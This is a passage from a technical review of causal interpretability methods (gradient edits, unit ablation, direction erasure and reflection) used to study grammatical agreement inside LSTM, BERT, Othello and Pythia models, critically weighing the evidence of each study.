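In the 2018 experiment, correcting the grammatical number encoded in the hidden states improved the output. By Harding's test for misrepresentation, this is mainly evidence that some states held the wrong number. To test whether a network uses information, Harding instead proposes reducing that information and checking whether the output gets worse. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) pairs the same kinds of edits with the same claims.

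Harding also requires that either kind of edit leave other properties alone, according to classifiers for those properties. In *The man with the children [MASK] at us*, for example, a researcher might remove the grammatical number of *man* and *children* from BERT's state. If *waves* and *wave* then become equally likely, BERT seems to have been using that information. But the edit may also have scrambled BERT's analysis of the sentence structure, which could have the same effect. The perplexity check in the 2018 study doesn't address this. Harding further argues that the edit should work on every classifier that is a plausible stand-in for the rest of the network, which in practice means training several classifiers and checking the edit against all of them.

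A good reply on behalf of the 2018 study is that correcting a state can improve the output only if the rest of the network responds to the change. The classifiers were trained on number labels, without access to the weights that choose the verb. After the edit, the network had to carry the change across at least three words and turn it into a preference for one form of a verb, often in a nonsensical sentence. If the classifiers had found something like S in the two-unit network, the edit would not have affected the choice of verb. So the gain, as far as it is reliable, is evidence that the LSTM can take the number from the directions the classifiers found. The experiment doesn't show how much the LSTM's normal choice depends on those directions.

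### Pushing towards either reading

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, later avoided the problem of a single correct answer by using sentences with two possible readings. In *The woman saw the boy and the dog [MASK] falling*, the missing word can be *was*, if only the dog is falling, or *were*, if both the boy and the dog are. They edited BERT's states towards each reading in turn and compared the results.

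Their classifiers predicted sentence structure instead of grammatical number. One kind predicted the distance between two words in the sentence's grammatical tree, and another predicted each word's depth. For each of 243 sentences like the one above, they changed the state by gradient descent until the classifier's error had not improved for 5,000 updates in a row, whereas the 2018 edit was a single step. They then passed the edited state through BERT's remaining layers.

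Using the best distance classifier, a three-layer one, edits to layers 6 to 14, among others, raised the probability of plural verbs when they were made towards the plural reading. In layers 4 to 21, these edits raised it more than edits towards the singular reading. Edits using this classifier also worked on sentences like *When the dog scratched the vet [MASK] ran*, where one reading calls for an adverb and the other for a noun or pronoun. Edits using the depth classifier had no consistent effect, although that classifier was also accurate.

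Tucker and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions. Their classifiers again identified the sentence structure well, and the edits changed that structure as intended, but the answers didn't change to match. The answers depended more on which layer was edited than on which reading of the sentence the edit favored. Tucker and colleagues suggest that this version of BERT may not use the syntactic information the classifiers detect.

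These failures help the case for gradient edits. If every edit through an accurate classifier changed the output, we could learn nothing about that classifier from a change. The failures are also relevant to the suspicion that such edits work like adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. Tucker and colleagues reply that an adversarial attack is meant to produce a wrong answer, whereas their edits move the state between two valid readings. Their edits are also designed to change only the classifier's output, and BERT's own answer may or may not change.

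### Changing one disc on an Othello board

The best-known later use of the technique is in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which trained an eight-layer transformer on the move lists of 20 million random games of Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The transformer never received a board or the rules, but its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

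Classifiers with one hidden layer could tell from the transformer's state whether each square was empty, black or white. In the seventh layer, their error rate was 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then changed a single square, for example from white to black, using the same kind of gradient step as in 2018:

```
new x = x - step size * gradient of the error on the altered board
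```

One edit wasn't enough, because each layer of a transformer can use the states at earlier moves, and those still reflected the original board. In one of their examples, the disc had its old colour again in the very next layer. They therefore repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth to the last, and in that example the later edits persisted. An LSTM can't access its earlier states, so it can restore an edited number only from whatever else its current state contains.

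Li and colleagues scored the edits by comparing the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board has ten legal moves, they take the model's ten most probable moves and count as errors both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 altered boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

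This is much stronger evidence than the gain of three sentences. The target was false, so the edit couldn't succeed by moving a nearly correct model to the right answer. The required change was also more specific, because a disc makes a move legal or illegal only in combination with other discs, so the network had to combine the new colour with the rest of the board. Editing only the deepest layers changed the classifiers' predictions but left too little computation for the model to adapt its moves. This suggests that the successful edits didn't simply push the output towards particular moves.

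A successful edit doesn't show that the classifier's labels match the network's own representation, though. Linear classifiers for black, white and empty had error rates above 20%, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network stores the board in a nonlinear form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear classifiers then reached 99.6% accuracy. Adding a fixed vector for "mine" or "yours" in each layer left 0.10 errors, about the same as the gradient edit's 0.12. The gradient edit had worked well with a classifier for black and white, even though the network apparently doesn't compute with those labels.

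Nanda and colleagues also found signs that the model may have a way to find legal moves without using the edited board state. Late in a game, the model often arrived at the full set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that a simpler method may be enough when few squares are empty. Yet their edits still worked on 1,000 late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, and they conclude that the model still uses the board late in the game. If the model has two methods, a successful edit shows that one of them can control the answer, but not which one produced it before the edit.

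### How much else the edit changes

An edit can also succeed by changing something other than its target. This is especially a concern for gradient edits because, according to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), they have fewer theoretical guarantees against damaging other properties.

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured the damage for subject-verb agreement in BERT. They used Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences and edited the subject's number at the position of the missing verb. In *the boy with the keys [MASK] the door*, an edit from singular to plural should change the number of *boy* and leave that of *keys* alone. To check both, they trained separate "validation" classifiers on other sentences, chosen so that the two nouns' numbers were unrelated. These classifiers were 99.4% accurate for the subject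 and 88.4% for the other noun in the last layer.

They scored each edit in two ways:

- Completeness is the probability that the validation classifier gives to the new number of the subject.
- Selectivity measures how little the classifier's prediction for the other noun changes, with 1 meaning no change. (Hewitt and Liang used the same word for a different measure.) A score of 0.40 would result, for example, if the probability of that noun's correct number fell from 90% to 36%.

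In the last layer, three kinds of gradient edit had completeness between 0.73 and 0.89 but selectivity of only 0.37 to 0.40. An edit that pushes the state along directions found by linear classifiers had completeness of 1.00 and selectivity of 0.72. In layers 1 to 9, the gradient edits balanced the two measures better than the linear edit did. Canby and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers may store number less linearly, which would suit the nonlinear classifiers behind their gradient edits.

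These figures show that an edit aimed at one noun's number can also change another's, though they don't carry over directly to the 2018 LSTM, where the edit was made at the subject, before any attractor. An edit can also have a large effect on the verb without being limited to the subject's number. Before any editing, BERT chose the right verb form 98.62% of the time. Gradient edits could reverse these choices about as thoroughly as the linear method, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting. At those strengths, they changed the subject's number almost completely and disturbed the other noun's number even more.

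## Switching off single units

A gradient edit changes hundreds of activations at once, so even when it corrects the verb, it doesn't show which units encode whether the subject is singular or plural. Researchers can instead ablate a single unit by fixing it at zero, then count how many more verbs the model gets wrong. This doesn't require a classifier, and a network with 1,300 units is small enough to test every unit.

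### Plots of single units

Linzen and colleagues began the search for number units in 2016 by plotting the activity of all 50 units in the LSTM they had trained on number labels. The network read 80 constructed sentence openings, 40 like *the toys of the boy*, where the next verb must agree with *toys*, and 40 like *the toys that the boy*, where it must agree with *boy*. It chose the correct verb number after every opening with *of* and made three errors after those with *that*. One unit, Unit 1, tracked the grammatical number of *toys* throughout the *of* phrase. In the other openings, it reset at *that* and then tracked the number of *boy*.

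The network failed on a longer opening, *the houses that the man from the office across the street*, where the next verb should be singular to match *man*. Unit 1 was correct at first but gradually came to behave as if there were no embedded clause. Unit 0 still indicated the embedded clause at the end, so the network's state contained the information it needed even though its answer was wrong. Units 46 and 27 had simpler patterns. Unit 46 stored the number of the main subject, and Unit 27 followed the latest noun.

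Linzen and colleagues say that this analysis "only scratches the surface". Plots like these are weak evidence that a unit does anything. In the invented two-unit network, a plot of S would look just like the plot of Unit 46, even though S has no effect on the verb. Someone who looks through 50 plots for clear patterns is also likely to find a few.

A much larger study confirms that a unit's response is a poor guide to its importance. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested seven transformers on 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they found the 1% of units whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The units found in two halves of the data overlapped by 63% to 95%. Ablating these units lowered accuracy by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units, so they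 mattered as a group. But the phenomena whose units overlapped most were not those where ablation lowered accuracy most, and in one model the average drop was only 0.76%.

### Two units out of 1,300

Lakretz and colleagues ablated every unit of Gulordava and colleagues' English language model, one at a time. They tested each damaged network on template sentences such as *the boy greets the guy* and *the boy near the car greets the guy*, using 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They left out relative clauses, which contain a second verb with its own subject.

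Only two units, both in the second layer, reduced accuracy to around chance on the harder sentences when switched off. Unit 776 matters when the subject is plural and unit 988 when it is singular. The table gives percent accuracy for the verb, and a dash means accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Sentence | Intact network | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The boys near the car greet* | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
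| *The boys near the cars greet* | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| *The boys near Pat greet* | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| *The boys near the car kindly greet* | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| *The boys openly and deliberately greet* | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| *The boy near the cars greets* | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| *The boy near the cars kindly greets* | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| *The boy openly and deliberately greets* | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
| Wikipedia sentences from the 2016 test | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

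This is better evidence than a classifier's score that the network uses the information, since removing one unit out of 1,300 makes it choose the wrong verb in nearly half of the sentences with an attractor. The effect also depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, so ablating these units doesn't simply break the network. On the Wikipedia sentences, however, only unit 776 had a large effect. Lakretz and colleagues don't explain why, but they take it as a reason to use constructed sentences, which can reveal effects that disappear in a mixed collection.

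Although accuracy was 54% without unit 988, the rest of the network may still have had information about the subject. After *the boy near the cars*, the latest noun favours the plural verb. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the model also favours plural verbs in general, because English uses the same form for the infinitive, which makes that form more frequent. If those were the only influences left, accuracy should have been well below 50%, so some other part of the state was probably still favouring the singular.

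### How the gates protect the number

The plots of the two units' gates look much like the worked example with the protected unit. For a singular subject, unit 988 goes through these steps:

1. At the subject, the forget gate is near 0, which clears the old memory, and the input gate opens to write a negative value.
2. From then until the verb, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so the attractor barely changes the memory.
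3. Just before the verb, the output gate opens and the stored value affects the word probabilities.

When the subject is plural, the input gate of unit 988 stays shut at the subject, and unit 776 stores a negative value instead. The output weights fit these roles. Unit 988 has negative weights to singular verb forms, so its negative value raises the score of *greets*. Lakretz and colleagues also checked two arbitrary units for comparison, and their output weights did not separate singular from plural forms.

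The real units differ from this scheme in that their input gate is still slightly open at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, since in a phrase like *the car keys* the second noun determines the number.

The two units also suppress each other. Each has positive weights to the other's input and forget gates, but its activity is negative, so it pushes those gates shut. This makes it less likely that both units will store a number at once.

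### Ten units that follow the latest noun

No single ablation had much effect on easy sentences like *the boys greet the guy*, so the network must have other ways to carry number over short distances. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten more units in the second layer with separate output weights for singular and plural verbs. Each one encodes the number of the most recent noun. They call these short-range units, and they call units 776 and 988 long-range units.

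Ablating all ten short-range units together reduced accuracy on the easy sentences more than ablating random sets of ten did (p < 0.01 on every type, from 1,000 random sets). Lakretz and colleagues don't report by how much. This explains how a number unit can be essential in *the boys near the car greet* but unnecessary in *the boys greet*.

### A unit that follows the sentence structure

To find out what controls the gates of the number units, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear regression to predict syntactic depth, the number of grammatical phrases still open at each word. In *ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing*, the depth rises to 6 at *teachers* and drops to 2 at *are*. Depth tends to increase with a word's position in the sentence, so they selected 4,033 word positions where the two were unrelated. The regression explained 85% of the variation in depth.

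A few units had unusually large weights in this regression. Ablating them together reduced accuracy on sentences with an attractor more than ablating random sets of the same size, although for *the boys near the car greet* the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.052). The memory of one of these units, unit 1150, consistently increased from the subject to the verb and dropped right after, even when there were two other nouns and verbs in between.

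Unit 1150 also has exceptionally strong connections to the number units. Its weights to their forget gates are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 below. A gate is the sigmoid of a weighted sum. Suppose that everything else adds up to 0, and that unit 1150 contributes +4 to the forget gate and −3 to the input gate:

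```
between subject and verb:  f = sigmoid(4) = 0.98    i = sigmoid(-3) = 0.05
after the verb:            f = sigmoid(-4) = 0.02   i = sigmoid(3) = 0.95
```

The first line has the gate values of the protected unit in the earlier worked example. When unit 1150 turns negative after the verb, the gates reverse and the number unit can store the number of a new subject.

Lakretz and colleagues conclude that simple shortcuts can't fully explain how the network handles agreement, because a signal about sentence structure controls the number units. The pattern and the weights both support this, but the ablations make the role of unit 1150 less certain. The researchers switched off the 1,300 units one at a time, and only switching off 776 or 988 consistently reduced accuracy to around chance. If unit 1150 alone controlled the gates of both number units, removing it should have reduced accuracy at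 least as much. Other units probably help control those gates.

### When the number units are right and the verb is wrong

Lakretz and colleagues mention that the long-range units are "almost always" right even when the model chooses the wrong verb. They suggest that the short-range units interfere. For example, if a long-range unit raises the score of *is* 2.74 above the score of *are*, and ten short-range units each shift the difference by 0.3 towards *are*, the final difference is 2.74 − 3.0 = −0.26. *Are* then gets about 56% of the two verbs' combined probability, although the long-range unit still stores the correct grammatical number and affects the output.

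This would mean that the attractor sometimes outweighs the subject's number without overwriting it. The 2018 classifier results seemed to support overwriting, but both observations could be correct. A classifier that reads 650 coordinates may mostly detect the many units that follow the latest noun, while one or two others still hold the subject's number.

The remark is qualitative, however, and Lakretz and colleagues do not report how often the long-range units were right. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) provide further support from the same network in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*. They traced the subject's influence on the verb path by path and found it concentrated on one route through the LSTM and on the same two units. An attractor added an opposing influence along a similar route but did not reduce the subject's own.

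### The choice of zero

A unit fixed at zero is still part of the network, which multiplies that zero by its output weights, and zero may be a meaningful value. For example, the input gate of unit 988 stays shut when the subject is plural, so the unit's memory should remain near zero. Setting the unit to zero therefore puts it in roughly the state it would have after a plural subject.

A hypothetical unit shows how much this matters. It outputs −0.7 after singular subjects and 0 after plural ones, and its weights are −2 to *is* and +2 to *are*. The table shows how much the unit favours *is* over *are*.

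| Subject | Normal | Fixed at zero | Fixed at its average, −0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | 2.8 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Plural | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |

Setting the unit's activation to zero hurts performance only on singular subjects, so the unit looks like a "singular unit". Replacing the activation with its average instead weakens the correct answer for singular subjects and strengthens the wrong one for plural subjects, so the unit appears to matter for both.

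Lu and colleagues raise this objection to the 2019 experiment and suggest that zero may not be a neutral value for number. In their analysis, both units influenced the verb whether the subject was singular or plural, and they were the only important units when the verb came right after the subject. The second finding is hard to reconcile with the effect of ablating the ten short-range units, unless the two methods measure different things. A unit can influence a verb's score even if the network would still choose correctly without it.

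The choice of replacement value doesn't always change the conclusion. Kryvosheieva and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the units' values with averages. Still, the labels "singular unit" and "plural unit" depend partly on using zero as the replacement. The ablation also lasts for the whole sentence, so the drop in accuracy alone can't show at which word the unit's value mattered.

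### Backup copies and other networks

Ablating units one at a time can also miss backup copies of the subject's number, as it did with the ten short-range units. Testing every pair in a network with 1,300 units would take 844,350 ablations, and testing every larger group is impractical. A small drop from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the unit, though a large drop is still good evidence that it does.

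Only a footnote in the 2019 study addresses whether other networks develop such units. It reports that the key findings also held for other random seeds and settings. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, tested this more thoroughly with 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights.

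Ablating a single unit did not bring any of the Italian models down to chance. In the model trained by Gulordava and colleagues, ablating the most important unit, 815, lowered accuracy from 94% to 75% for plural subjects with a singular attractor, and from 98% to 95% for singular subjects with a plural attractor. Lakretz and colleagues ranked the units by their individual effects and ablated the top ones together. For plural subjects with a singular attractor, ablating two units was enough on average to reach chance, and no model needed more than three. Ablating more units lowered accuracy to around 10%.

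At 10% accuracy, the models were choosing the singular verb almost every time. Lakretz and colleagues infer that the models choose the singular by default and mainly need memory for the plural. The singular attractor could also explain the errors, but accuracy fell less for singular subjects with a plural attractor. Their English model, however, seemed to lean towards the plural.

In 19 of the 20 models, the most important unit had the same gate pattern as the English number units. In seven of these, that unit stored both singular and plural, with opposite signs, whereas the English network used a separate unit for each. The models also had a few units for gender. Ablating three of them cut accuracy on adjectives to 56% for masculine subjects with a feminine attractor and 52% for feminine subjects with a masculine attractor.

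LSTMs trained this way typically have a small group of number units, but they don't usually have a single unit whose removal reduces accuracy to chance. The Italian study did not look for an equivalent of unit 1150, the syntax unit, and the detailed evidence for such a unit still comes from one English network.

### Two subjects at once

If so few units can carry a subject's grammatical number past an attractor, the network should have trouble when a sentence requires it to carry two at once. In *the son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids*, it has to hold the number of *son* until *avoids*, and the number of *girl* past *fathers* until *loves*. Lakretz and colleagues predicted that the number of *son* would occupy the long-range units, and that agreement on *loves* would suffer even though *loves* is closer to its subject.

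They expected this only if the model had to hold both numbers at the same time and carry each across other words. Four sentence types separate these conditions. The table gives the results for the verb of the embedded clause, such as *loves*, when its subject differs in number from the main subject. The original sentences are in Italian.

| Type | Example | Prediction | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive, short | *The son says that the boy loves* | Good | Almost no errors |
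| Successive, long | *The son says that the friend next to the boy knows* | Good | Almost no errors |
| Nested, short | *The son that the boy observes avoids* | None | Many errors, but better than chance |
| Nested, long | *The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids* | Poor | Worse than chance |

The activity of unit 815 fits this explanation. In the successive sentences, the unit returned to about zero after *says* and then stored the number of the second subject. In the nested sentences, it held the number of *son* until *avoids*. The model did better than chance on the main verb, as predicted. In the short nested sentences, the short-range units can presumably carry the number of *boy* to the next word.

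The researchers also tested 61 Italian speakers, asking whether people have a similar limit. Participants read 540 sentences, one word every half second, and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. A third of the sentences had a verb with the wrong number, and a failure to notice it counted as an agreement error. There were two predictions for sentences in which the two subjects differ in number:

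- People will make more errors on the embedded verb than on the main verb. This was confirmed, although the main verb is further from its subject.
- Differing subjects will cause more trouble for the embedded verb when a phrase separates it from its subject. People did make more errors in the longer sentences, but the interaction was not significant.

On the embedded verb of the long nested sentences, people scored just above chance (p = 0.028) and the model scored below it. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that people might be able to hold two grammatical numbers in memory but not three, though they didn't test this. The comparison is indirect because people had to notice a wrong verb after reading it, while the model only had to give the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one.

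Researchers correctly predicted the LSTM's failure from its internal structure, which they had not done from a plot or a classifier. But other mechanisms can produce the same failure. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2, a transformer from 2019, on English versions of the nested sentences. GPT-2 made almost no errors on the embedded verb in short sentences. With three more words, as in *the keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red*, all four versions did worse than chance on *holds*. The English LSTM also failed when singular and plural were swapped (*the key that the men near the cabinet hold*), but GPT-2 did not.

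A single unit can also store more than one grammatical number. Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021), in *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, trained small LSTMs on an artificial language with many nested clauses. In one network, unit 23 stored the numbers of three nouns at once. Its value depended strongly on the number of the noun needed for the next verb and slightly on the numbers of the others. Ablating it brought accuracy close to chance on several of the outer verbs when their subjects were singular, while ablating any single unit had little effect on the innermost verb. Even so, none of the networks reliably handled deeper nesting than they had seen in training. The limit in the Italian models may therefore reflect how rarely Wikipedia sentences require two numbers at once, rather than how much an LSTM unit can store.

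### Ablation in a newer model

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found a similarly small mechanism in Pythia-1b, a transformer with a billion parameters. It consists of 18 of the model's roughly 131,000 neurons and one attention head, a component that moves information from earlier words to later ones. Ten of the neurons act at the subject. They respond strongly to plural nouns, but respond to singular nouns no more than to words that aren't nouns. The head carries the subject's number to the last word before the verb, where the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb.

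Yao and colleagues ablated the whole group at once, replacing its values with averages instead of zeros. On sentences like *the key to the cabinet is*, this cut the model's preference for the correct verb by 78%, from 3.48 to 0.76 on a logarithmic scale. The reduction was 67% to 86% on other sentence types, including real sentences from Wikipedia. The researchers don't consider the group a complete mechanism, since another head and some neurons at the preposition also encode grammatical number. Some of the eight neurons near the verb reduce the preference for the correct form.

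The mechanism also changed during training. Pythia-1b was already 99.0% accurate on agreement after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, but at that point two different attention heads carried most of the number information. The head that dominates in the finished model took over by step 18,000. In ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model, the leading heads also changed after the model had learned agreement, and most runs came to rely on fewer neurons. Ablating the same component at two points in training can therefore give very different results, even if the model's accuracy has hardly changed.

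## Removing or reversing a direction in the hidden state

Ablation fixes one coordinate of the state at zero. When a property is spread over many coordinates, a researcher can instead set a weighted combination of them to zero, which removes the part of the state that lies along one direction. Reversing that part can make a state that encodes a singular subject encode a plural one. A subspace edit removes or reverses everything the state contains along the chosen directions, whereas the size of the 2018 gradient edit depended on the classifier's error.

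### Finding the directions

Most of these experiments use iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out* as a way to remove unwanted information, such as gender stereotypes, from word vectors:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the states.
2. Rescale its weight vector to length 1. This is the first direction, b_1.
3. Remove from every state its component along b_1. The classifier now gives every state the same answer.
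4. Train a new classifier on the changed states and remove its direction too.
5. Repeat until no new classifier does better than always giving the most common answer.

Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, because the changed states have nothing left along those.

The two-coordinate classifier from earlier, with w = (2, -1), shows why one round of removal may not be enough. It labelled (0.6, 0.2) plural and (0.1, 0.6) singular. Removing its direction turns these states into (0.2, 0.4) and (0.26, 0.52). The classifier now gives both a score of 0, but the singular state is still further from the origin. If that holds for singular states in general, a second classifier can learn to tell them apart by distance. Removing the second classifier's direction as well would leave every state at (0, 0), which erases all other information too. In a layer with 650 units, removing two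 directions would still leave 648 dimensions.

Ravfogel and colleagues removed directions from word vectors over 35 rounds. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a classifier with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. "Erased" therefore means only that a linear classifier can't find the property. An LSTM passes its state through several nonlinear functions at every word, so it might still be able to use the remaining information.

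The number of rounds is also weak evidence of how many directions the network uses. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds did, and changed the rest of the word vectors less.

### Erasing and reflecting

Once a researcher has the directions, one formula covers both kinds of edit:

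```
x' = x - a * sum over j of (x . b_j) * b_j
```

The number a sets the strength. With one direction, b = (2, -1) / √5 = (0.894, -0.447), and the state x = (0.6, 0.2):

```
x . b = 0.6 * 0.894 - 0.2 * 0.447 = 0.447
(x . b) * b = (0.4, -0.2)

a = 1:  x' = (0.6, 0.2) - (0.4, -0.2) = (0.2, 0.4)
a = 2:  x' = (0.6, 0.2) - (0.8, -0.4) = (-0.2, 0.6)
a = 5:  x' = (0.6, 0.2) - (2.0, -1.0) = (-1.4, 1.2)
```

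The classifier originally gave this state a 0.73 probability of being plural. With a = 1, the edit erases the component, and the probability becomes 0.50. With a = 2, it reverses the component's sign, and the probability becomes 0.27. The edit multiplies the component by 1 − a, so a = 5 makes it four times as large, with the opposite sign, and the probability drops to 0.02. Several of the experiments below use this strength. As with the gradient edit, success at this strength doesn't show how much the network normally relies on the component.

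Reflection also requires the two values to lie on opposite sides of zero. If plural states have a component of 4 and singular states 2, reflecting them gives −4 and −2. A classifier with its threshold at 3 then labels both singular, so the edit changes plural to singular but not the reverse. Reflecting around the original average, 3, instead turns 4 into 2 and 2 into 4.

### From erasing to reversing

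Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and measured how well it still predicted words. Erasing broad part-of-speech categories removed 264 of the layer's 768 dimensions and lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing 264 random directions lowered it only to 89.7%, so most of the drop came from losing those particular directions. A classifier could also tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer. But erasing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy in predicting words.

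The random control also shows when erasing is uninformative. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 dimensions to erase labels for grammatical relations, such as subject and object. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but it also fell to 12.3% when 738 random directions were removed instead.

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, reversed a property instead of erasing it. In *the skater the officers love is happy*, the verb *is* lies outside the relative clause and agrees with *skater*. They edited BERT's state at the masked verb to encode a position inside the clause, where a verb would agree with *officers*. They also made the opposite edit, which should help BERT choose *is*. Their method, AlterRep, pushes the state to a chosen side of the boundary between the property's two values, whichever side it started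 on, so it can also strengthen a value that is already there.

They used eight directions, and edits that crossed to the other side were as strong as a = 5 in the formula. They trained the classifiers only on past-tense sentences, in which most verbs don't show number, so the directions were unlikely to capture number by accident. Every layer contained information about clause boundaries, but only edits in the middle layers changed agreement as English grammar predicts.

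Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, got a much larger effect by editing the encoding of number itself. They decided in advance that accuracy near 50% would mean the edit had erased the number, and accuracy near 0% would mean it had reversed it. Editing every word in BERT's eighth layer, with eight directions and a = 5, lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 15.4%. Editing only the subject's position lowered accuracy only to 57.5%.

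The difference came from sentences like *the author that admires the teachers is happy*, where *admires* also shows that the subject is singular. In *the author that the teachers admire is happy*, only *author* shows this, and editing that one position in the early layers brought accuracy close to zero. In the last layers, including layer 12, directions found at the subject's position had no effect, but directions found at the verb's position lowered accuracy to 7.6%.

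Hao and Linzen also edited words that have no grammatical number and found no effect on how well BERT predicted them. Editing those words along eight random directions multiplied perplexity by 52.8. The contrast is good evidence that the number directions encode little besides number. The random edit also shows how destructive a strong edit can be when its directions are badly chosen, which matters for an LSTM study that used the same formula and strength.

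### Case marking in a Hindi-Urdu LSTM

In *A LSTM language model learns Hindi-Urdu case-agreement interactions*, Ozaki, Bhatt and Dillon (2025) applied this edit to a language model with the same design as Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM. They trained it on about 246 million morphemes (stems and endings) of Hindi text.

Verb agreement in Hindi-Urdu depends on case markers. The ergative marker *-ne* appears on the subjects of transitive verbs that describe completed actions, and the accusative marker *-ko* appears on specific or definite objects. The verb agrees with the subject if the subject has no marker, and otherwise with the object if the object has none. If both have markers, the verb is masculine by default. In *Rahul kitaab paṛhtaa thaa* (Rahul used to read a book), the verb is masculine to match *Rahul*. In *Rahul-ne kitaab paṛhii thii* (Rahul had read a book), it is feminine to match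 *kitaab* (book).

Ozaki and colleagues generated 320,000 sentence openings, most of them nonsensical, each with a subject and an object of different genders and a verb stem. The model had to give more probability to the verb endings of the correct gender. It did so 81% of the time, but it favoured masculine endings. When neither noun had a marker, it was right for 78% of masculine subjects and 61% of feminine ones.

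To separate sensitivity from this bias, they used d′. They took the rates at which the model chooses masculine when masculine is correct and when feminine is correct, converted both to standard scores, and subtracted the second from the first. With no markers, the rates are 78% and 39%, so d′ = 0.77 − (−0.27) = 1.04. A d′ of 0 means that the model doesn't distinguish the two cases, and a negative value means that it systematically picks the wrong gender.

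They found ergative directions in the state after the subject and again after the object, and accusative directions after the object. They then paused the model at one of these points, reversed the case with a = 5 and let the model continue. The table gives the predicted and actual effects of reversing ergative case after the subject and accusative case after the object. The prediction is "chance" where the verb should become masculine by default, since its form would then no longer depend on either noun's gender.

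| Markers | Agrees with | d′ before | Ergative edit: predicted / found | Accusative edit: predicted / found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Subject | 1.04 | Reversed / reversed | Above chance / above chance |
| *-ko* only | Subject | 3.16 | Chance / chance | Above chance / above chance |
| *-ne* only | Object | 1.96 | Reversed / about chance | Chance / above chance |

Ozaki and colleagues conclude that the model encodes both cases linearly and uses this encoding to compute agreement. The edits don't support this conclusion for accusative case. In the first two rows, nothing important was predicted to change, so an edit that did nothing would also have passed. An effect was predicted only in the last row, and there the verb still agreed with the object. The model may still use accusative case, because the classifiers may have found the wrong directions. Sentences with both markers could have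 provided another test, since removing *-ko* should make the verb agree with the object. But the correct answer in those sentences is always masculine, so d′ doesn't apply.

The ergative results are more encouraging. Reversing the case of an unmarked subject lowered d′ by about 2.5, enough to make the model agree with the object. General damage to the state would normally push d′ towards zero, not past it. However, Ozaki and colleagues did not compare their edit with edits along random directions, and they acknowledge that the result would not be meaningful if random edits lowered d′ by a similar amount.

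A more specific explanation is that a strong edit right after the subject may have removed the model's information about the subject's gender. With no markers, the object would then be the only noun left to agree with, and because it always has the other gender, d′ would become negative. With *-ko* on the object, no usable noun would remain, and the model would perform at chance. These outcomes match the first two results, and neither requires a change in the model's case assignment.

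This alternative explains the third result less well. When the subject has *-ne*, the verb should agree with the object, so losing the subject's gender should do little harm. Yet d′ dropped from 1.96 to about 0. Either the edit partly removed the ergative marking, as Ozaki and colleagues intended, or it also damaged how the model processed the object. A random control would help to decide between these explanations, as would using a classifier to check whether the subject's gender survived the edit.

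Reversing ergative case after the object also affected agreement, though less. Ozaki and colleagues take this as a sign that the model doesn't determine agreement as soon as it has read the subject, but keeps the case information for later, though they call this "a very weak conclusion". The smaller effect is also hard to interpret because they describe editing the "hidden layer vectors" and don't mention the LSTM's cell state. If they left the cell state alone, it could have kept the original case and restored it at the next word.

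The study gives fairly good evidence that ergative directions in the LSTM's state can affect agreement, but much weaker evidence that the effect comes from case alone.

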